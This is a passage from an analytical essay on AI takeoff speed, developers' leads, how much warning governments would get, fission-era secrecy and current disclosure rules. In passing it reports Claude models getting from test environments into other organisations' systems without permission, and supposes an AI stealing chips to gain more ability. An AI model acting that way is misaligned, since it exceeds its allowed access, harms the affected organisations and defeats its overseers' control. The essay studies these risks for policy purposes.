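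Alexander and Byrnes both expect a short exploitation lag, but Alexander expects the new paradigm to continue the old trend. The transformer is a good precedent, since its advantage over older networks grew steadily with computing budgets. But the existing stock of chips could produce a jump. If Byrnes is right that the new paradigm needs a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, a company with enough chips to train one GPT-4 could train a thousand human-level systems in the same time, or one far larger system.

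### How long thirty person-years takes

A person-year is an amount of work, so its length in calendar time depends on how many people share it and how well it divides. If *W* person-years of work go to *n* people, and a fraction *s* has to be done in sequence, the project takes

*T* = *W* [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*] years.

Thirty person-years of work takes 300 people about five weeks if it divides perfectly. If a tenth of it must be done in sequence, that part alone takes three years, and the other 27 person-years add about a month.

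| Share done in sequence | 10 people | 300 people | 300 researchers, each ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 4 months |

If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, the full 30 person-years would take at least three years, however many people join, so it does not fit into Byrnes's two. For it to fit, more of the work would have to be done in parallel, or the total would have to be nearer the bottom of his range.

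Once most of the remaining time is sequential, adding researchers helps little, but faster researchers still help. AI researchers could be both numerous and fast, though their speed would shorten only the steps that consist of thinking and programming. Ten two-week training runs that each depend on the previous one would still take 20 weeks.

The formula also shows why AI would have to do the research in a scenario with millions of person-years of work. Ten thousand people would take a century to do one million person-years, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

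In past bandwagons, superconductor chemists and the Polymath group could try many improvements at once, but most cancer laboratories had to wait about seven years for DNA techniques to become routine before they could start.

### What the measured lags say about each assumption

The disagreement between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes comes down to a few assumptions that earlier breakthroughs can test, at least roughly.

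| Assumption | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| A much weaker version comes first | Superconductors, image recognition, prime gaps | Nuclear weapons |
| Several groups are already close | CRISPR in human cells | Superconductors in 1986, Zhang's proof in 2013 |
| Others notice at once | The diphoton signal, reasoning models | Superconductors (three months), Zener's paper on magnetism (about 40 years) |
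| Little further work brings most of the gain | Superconductors, prime gaps | Recombinant DNA, language models |

Yudkowsky is right that a breakthrough can come from a neglected direction, as high-temperature superconductors and AlexNet did. But the first version was usually weak, as Christiano would expect, and left other people plenty to improve.

Superconductivity comes closest to the speed Byrnes has in mind, but its rapid progress was in one measurement for one kind of material. Byrnes's scenario requires similarly quick improvement in nearly every intellectual skill, and none of these cases shows anything like it. Language models, the most general technology in the table, improved over years of research and spending.

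A handful of famous cases also cannot show how often either pattern occurs. Hanson's citation test could, but only if citations reflect the size of a discovery.

### When a lead matters

A lead matters most when it is long compared with the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts ten years, a project that starts six months ahead of its nearest rival is alone for the first 5 per cent of it, and its rivals will have anticipated most of the important changes. If the takeoff lasts three months, the same project finishes three months before its nearest rival begins.

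Bostrom used this comparison in *Superintelligence*. He thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project alone at the front, whereas one lasting decades would probably involve several. For anything in between, he thought it could go either way. To judge how large a lead might be, he compiled a table of the years in which countries first achieved various strategic technologies. Here are the first two countries in five of those races, with months added where there is a clear date:

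| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

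Some of these lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of August 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955, so by that standard the lag was 37 months. Similarly, the first American in space did not reach orbit, and the first who did, John Glenn, flew in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

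The shortest lags are between projects that were already running at the same time. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik, but its satellite programme was already under way. A country that starts after the leader succeeds usually needs much longer. China sent its first person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union, though it did not spend all of that time trying.

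In a ten-year takeoff, the second country in each of the five races would have reached the leader's starting point by about the halfway mark. In a three-month takeoff, only the second country in the race to put a person in space would have reached that point before the leader finished. Other AI companies have recently trailed the leaders by three to eight months on most measures, so the leaders' advantage is closer to those in the space race than to the American lead in nuclear weapons. An advantage of that size would matter little in a takeoff lasting a decade but could be decisive in one lasting a few months.

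But today's catch-up lags may not last through a takeoff, because followers learn partly from models that the leaders have released. Byrnes thinks the developers of his new paradigm may release nothing before it becomes superintelligent, in which case rivals could not learn from released models. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once they knew the method. A leak could therefore shorten the lag to a few weeks of training time, while good secrecy could make it longer than the takeoff.

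Even a short lead might be enough if the leader can use its power to gain more. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that steals some chips and uses the extra ability to steal more. A developer can also waste its lead or give it up on purpose. With a four-month lead, it can pause for safety tests for at most four months before its closest rival catches up, assuming the rival keeps working. Byrnes thinks this kind of restraint could realistically slow takeoff by months, but not by years.

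The history of the atomic bomb also shows that a leader may not use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Soviet spies in the American project helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner. The American lead was not enough for control of the world, at least for a government unwilling to start another war to get it.

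### Where the analogy with past bandwagons holds

Past bandwagons are a fairly good guide to how AI researchers respond to a published idea that takes few resources to test. Other groups would probably have working versions within weeks or months.

Cases like superconductors are a worse guide when an idea shows its value only at large scale, because rivals may lack the chips to use it. The nuclear and space programmes are better comparisons then, although the competitors were national governments. If Byrnes is right that his paradigm needs little computing power, the superconductor case is again the better guide.

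Secrecy also limits the comparison, because most lags measured in science start at publication and leave out the time before rivals hear of the method.

Theft also works differently in AI. Someone who stole the design of a TEA laser still had to learn how to build one, but a trained model is a file, and a thief with enough chips can run it without knowing how its developer made it. Theft could therefore close a gap in ability immediately while leaving the thief unable to produce the next model.

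The largest difference is that an AI breakthrough can help with the research that follows it, which none of the earlier discoveries could do. Researchers still had to work out for themselves which superconducting compound to try next or how to improve Zhang's proof, and they worked at much the same speed as before. An AI breakthrough can make its owner's researchers faster straight away, while rivals get the same help only when they have a comparable system or can buy access to one. Past catch-up lags don't reflect this advantage, so they probably understate how far a leader could pull ahead if it kept its best systems for its own use.

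## How much warning outsiders would get

A company that can use a breakthrough to speed up its own research has a good reason not to announce it. Governments and the public could then lose most of their time to prepare, even in a fairly slow takeoff. How much they would have left is a matter of subtraction:

*W* = *T* − *D*.

Here *T* is the time from the breakthrough to a dangerous capability, *D* is the delay before outsiders learn of the breakthrough, and *W* is the warning time. Outsiders get enough warning only if *W* is greater than *R*, the time they need to respond.

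If the capability takes 18 months to arrive and outsiders learn of the breakthrough after 10, they have 8 months of warning. If they need 12 months to respond, they finish 4 months late. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Case | *T* | *D* | *R* | Warning, months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 4 months late |
| The capability takes longer | 24 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2 months to spare |
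| Outsiders learn sooner | 18 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 2 months to spare |
| Outsiders respond faster | 18 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 months to spare |
| AI halves the research time | 9 | 10 | 12 | none | 13 months late |

Gaining six months on any of the three figures has the same effect, but AI is likely to change them by different amounts. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, which affects *T*, but parliaments have not sped up by a comparable amount.

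California introduced SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in January 2025, and the law took effect about twelve months later, in January 2026. But legislators had already debated and passed a similar bill, which the governor vetoed. The European Union took 52 months to go from the first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, to the first duties for developers of general-purpose models. Governments would act faster in an emergency, and some responses, such as tightening security at a data centre, don't need a law.

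Planners also need to know how much the delay varies, because the average alone doesn't show how often the warning would be long enough. If outsiders are equally likely to hear after 4 months or after 16, the average delay is still 10 months and the average warning is still 8. But the actual warning would be either 14 months, which is enough, or 2, which is close to useless.

### Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1945

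Nuclear physicists went from open publication to secrecy in about eighteen months, while several governments tried to work out what the others were doing.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium seemed to turn into much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting. The timeline in the American Institute of Physics' *nuclear fission* dates the publication of the first results to January 1939 and of Meitner and Frisch's explanation to February. Other physicists took up the subject at once. A year later Louis Turner of Princeton published a review with 133 references, according to JF Ptak Science Books' *turners bibliographic review of nuclear fission 1934 1940* (2013), though the references go back to 1934.

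Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep dangerous results from spreading. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he had proposed that physicists share such results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) quotes his fear that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

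A chain reaction is possible only if each split nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot's group assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

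Szilard nearly succeeded anyway. By early April he and his friends had won over the Columbia group, a rival group in Washington and two prominent British physicists, who expected the journal *Nature* to cooperate. Only the French refused, partly because a press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the same result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). As Szilard had feared, the publication led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

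Secrecy came in 1940, one result at a time. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia's George Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish. Later that year, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and they spent the war trying to get enough of a rare form of hydrogen instead. Turner agreed to withhold a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June, two physicists at Berkeley who had missed the connection with bombs published the first step of that route, and protests against the publication helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Within weeks, and without government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it.

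Weart lists the main discoveries that led to the bomb. Physicists published the ones made up to March 1939 but kept secret the three from spring 1940: that carbon would work as a moderator in a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for an explosion. Anyone counting papers would have thought American interest in fission had collapsed just as the research became most dangerous.

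Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of publications. He tried to keep up with uranium research in his spare time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject and inferred that other countries were building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in 1942, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

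In 1940 Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutrons from outside. A later post by JF Ptak Science Books repeats, at second hand, a Soviet physicist's recollection that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Silence of this kind is hard to interpret, because physicists also stop publishing when they lose interest or move to other war work, such as radar. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open, which made the absence of fission papers harder to notice. Flerov could infer something from the missing papers because fission had been such a busy subject and he knew what it might lead to.

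By then the Soviet government already had better evidence. In October 1941, Moscow had received a spy's copy of a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. *David Holloway's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes this and gives two reasons why nobody acted on the report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap.

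| Event | Date | Months before the first atomic test |
|---|---|---|
| First fission results in print | January 1939 | 78 |
| Estimate of neutrons per fission in *Nature* | April 1939 | 75 |
| British report reaches Moscow | October 1941 | 45 |
| Flerov writes to Stalin | April 1942 | 39 |
| Stalin orders a small research project | September 1942 | 34 |
| Stalin orders a crash programme | August 1945 | one month after |

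The Soviet crash programme of 1945 took 48 months to produce a bomb. At that speed, a programme started when the British report arrived would have finished about three months after the American test. In practice it would have taken longer, because the 1945 programme had a stolen American design and uranium from Germany. The Soviet government used almost none of its 45 months of warning, but even all of it would have been too little to get a bomb as soon as the Americans did.

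The delay *D* is therefore the time outsiders take to hear of a development plus the time they take to believe it. For example, the Soviet Union learned of the Allied work on an atomic bomb in 1941 but made building its own a top priority only after Hiroshima.

### What AI companies publish and what they keep back

The best-known early warning of an AI breakthrough was a leak. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project, by then code-named Strawberry, was meant to improve the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024.

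Outsiders therefore had 295 days, or nearly ten months, between the first report and the model. But Reuters could not see the letter, and solving school mathematics did not sound dangerous, so few readers could have known whether Q* was a breakthrough or just a rumor. Rivals released comparable models only after they could see what o1 did, and DeepSeek took about four months. If the company had not been in crisis, the news might not have come out in 2023 at all.

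AI companies had been disclosing less of their research for some time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers to share papers only after it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In the starting case above, outsiders have to learn of a breakthrough within six months to be ready in time, so a six-month embargo would use up all of that time.

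These restrictions also weaken the kind of signal that Flerov noticed. An outsider may suspect something if a laboratory that used to publish ten papers a year on a method suddenly publishes none, but a breakthrough won't change the publication record of a laboratory that already publishes nothing. Outsiders might still learn something when staff stop speaking at conferences or change subject, though a stricter contract could also explain either.

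A company can also keep a finished model internal. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it seven months later. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months. In 2026 an internal version of GPT-6 Astra helped lower the bound on prime gaps. Outsiders can learn from such results that internal models are ahead, but only in subjects where the company chooses to publicize its results.

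Outsiders have no regular measure of the gap. The closest thing they have is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the public learned this only when OpenAI published the record about nine months later. That delay is close to the ten months in the starting case, and OpenAI didn't have to publish the figures even then.

The release date can also be the wrong end point for measuring warning time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. A model that can do this is a risk from the day its developer first runs it. If that day is seven months before release, counting warning time up to the release overestimates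 it by seven months.

### Alarms and runways

Outsiders might hear of a breakthrough in time and still do nothing. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we should expect this. He cited a 1960s experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm helps more by making it socially acceptable to leave than by telling people about the fire.

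Yudkowsky thought that no event would play this role for general AI. Even the people closest to a technology can be badly wrong about how near it is. One of his examples was Fermi, who doubted in 1939 that a chain reaction would work and less than four years later ran the first one. After each advance in AI, experts could still name things that machines couldn't do, so people would always have a respectable reason to wait.

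ChatGPT is partial evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no signal everyone accepts as a reason to act. Within a year of its release in November 2022, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and many politicians had begun to treat the subject as urgent. But they did not agree on what the danger was or how soon it would come, and companies built larger models faster than before, so ChatGPT was not the kind of signal Yudkowsky meant.

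Levin and Maas (2020) looked for a warning sign that experts could measure in advance. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* defines a "runway" as a period in which researchers understand the remaining path to general AI well enough for a crash programme to finish it within a few years. Their model is the Manhattan Project. They argue that no amount of money would have produced a bomb in 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942, researchers had broken the work into separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at once.

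They describe this as growth in a problem's "surface area". In terms of the formula for thirty person-years of work, the surface area is large when the share *s* that people must do in sequence is small. They propose six signs to watch:

| Sign | What would suggest a runway |
|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Researchers can list the separate problems that would add up to general AI |
| Production function | They can estimate what extra chips, data or training time will buy |
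| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights |
| Parallelism | There are several ways round each obstacle, and teams can try them together |
| Feedback speed | Tests give quick results |
| Behaviour of key actors | Companies or governments suddenly change their spending, secrecy or policies |

Levin and Maas gave the last sign a lot of weight. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even several billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project, so they concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway. They estimated that a Manhattan Project scaled to the American economy in 2020 would cost about $80 billion a year at its peak, which they thought private companies could not afford. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about that much on AI data centres in one financial year.

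By Levin and Maas's test, some very well-informed people have acted for years as if the runway had begun. Several of the other signs are also present for language models, since developers can forecast how pretraining loss falls with more computing power, and equipment is their largest cost. But investors can be wrong. Levin and Maas mention an American military programme that spent about $100 million a year on AI from 1983 to 1993 in the mistaken belief that success was within reach. Heavy spending on language models also pays for products that people already want to buy, so it is weaker evidence than secret spending on a project with no customers would be.

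The signs would not help if the last step were a single insight that was cheap to implement. Levin and Maas allow for this case, which they call having no runway, but think it would be surprising because comparable projects, from the Moon landings to the Large Hadron Collider, all needed engineering on a huge scale. But their list consists of famous megaprojects, so it leaves out breakthroughs that needed far less, such as AlexNet, which needed only two graphics cards. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, the spending, the roadmap and the crash programme might all be missing, and the first sign would be the system itself.

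Measuring the runway could also do harm. A government that thinks it can reach general AI may decide that its rivals can too, and start a crash programme before they do. It would then have strong reason to hide what it knew. Levin and Maas accept this risk because they think governments guessing in private would be worse.

### What developers have to disclose

Disclosure rules for developers could shorten the delay *D*. The rules now in force mostly cover models and incidents, and it is much less clear that they would reveal a new method.

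California's SB 53 applies most heavily to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. State officials could therefore hear of a dangerous model before its release, but the public might not, because the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. SB 53 also protects employees who manage safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Such reports might be the most likely way for a research breakthrough to come out under the law, since an employee can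 describe a method as well as a model.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training calculations. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before the model is finished. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those that signed it also send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model above that threshold at about the time of release. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory could make a discovery in small experiments without having to tell the Commission anything until it planned a large run.

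Both thresholds are based on the assumption that danger comes with large amounts of computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half the computing of the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the Californian one. A breakthrough that greatly reduced the computing needed for training would make these rules less likely to apply, even though it is one of the developments outsiders would most want to know about.

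*The White House accord* of 29 September 2026 calls for more oversight inside the companies but not for disclosure to the public. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists under SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as after release, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor to assess them. The team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board.

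In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who looks at a model during training might well learn of a new method, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

The federal government may be getting more than this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government gets early access to the most advanced models and reviews them. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without its text, people outside government can't tell whether it covers research or only models that are nearly ready.

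| Rule | Who learns | A finished model | A research breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public at release; state officials sometimes earlier | Yes, above the threshold | Only through a risk summary or an employee |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission and its AI Office | Yes, sometimes before training ends | No, unless it leads to a large training run |
| White House accord | The company's auditor and board | Inside the company | Perhaps to the auditor, with no duty to pass it on |
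| Federal review framework | Federal officials | Probably | Unknown while the text is confidential |

A rule that covered research itself would run into Szilard's difficulty, because a public description of a dangerous method also reaches rivals and criminals. Breit's committee partly solved this problem in 1940. Physicists sent it their papers, and it passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of people. The papers kept their original dates so that the physicists would still get the credit. AI companies could file new methods with a government office on similar terms, and officials would then hear of a breakthrough before anyone had built a large model with it. But receiving a document is not enough. Beria had the British report for almost four years before Hiroshima, and officials would likewise need enough expertise to recognise what they had been sent.
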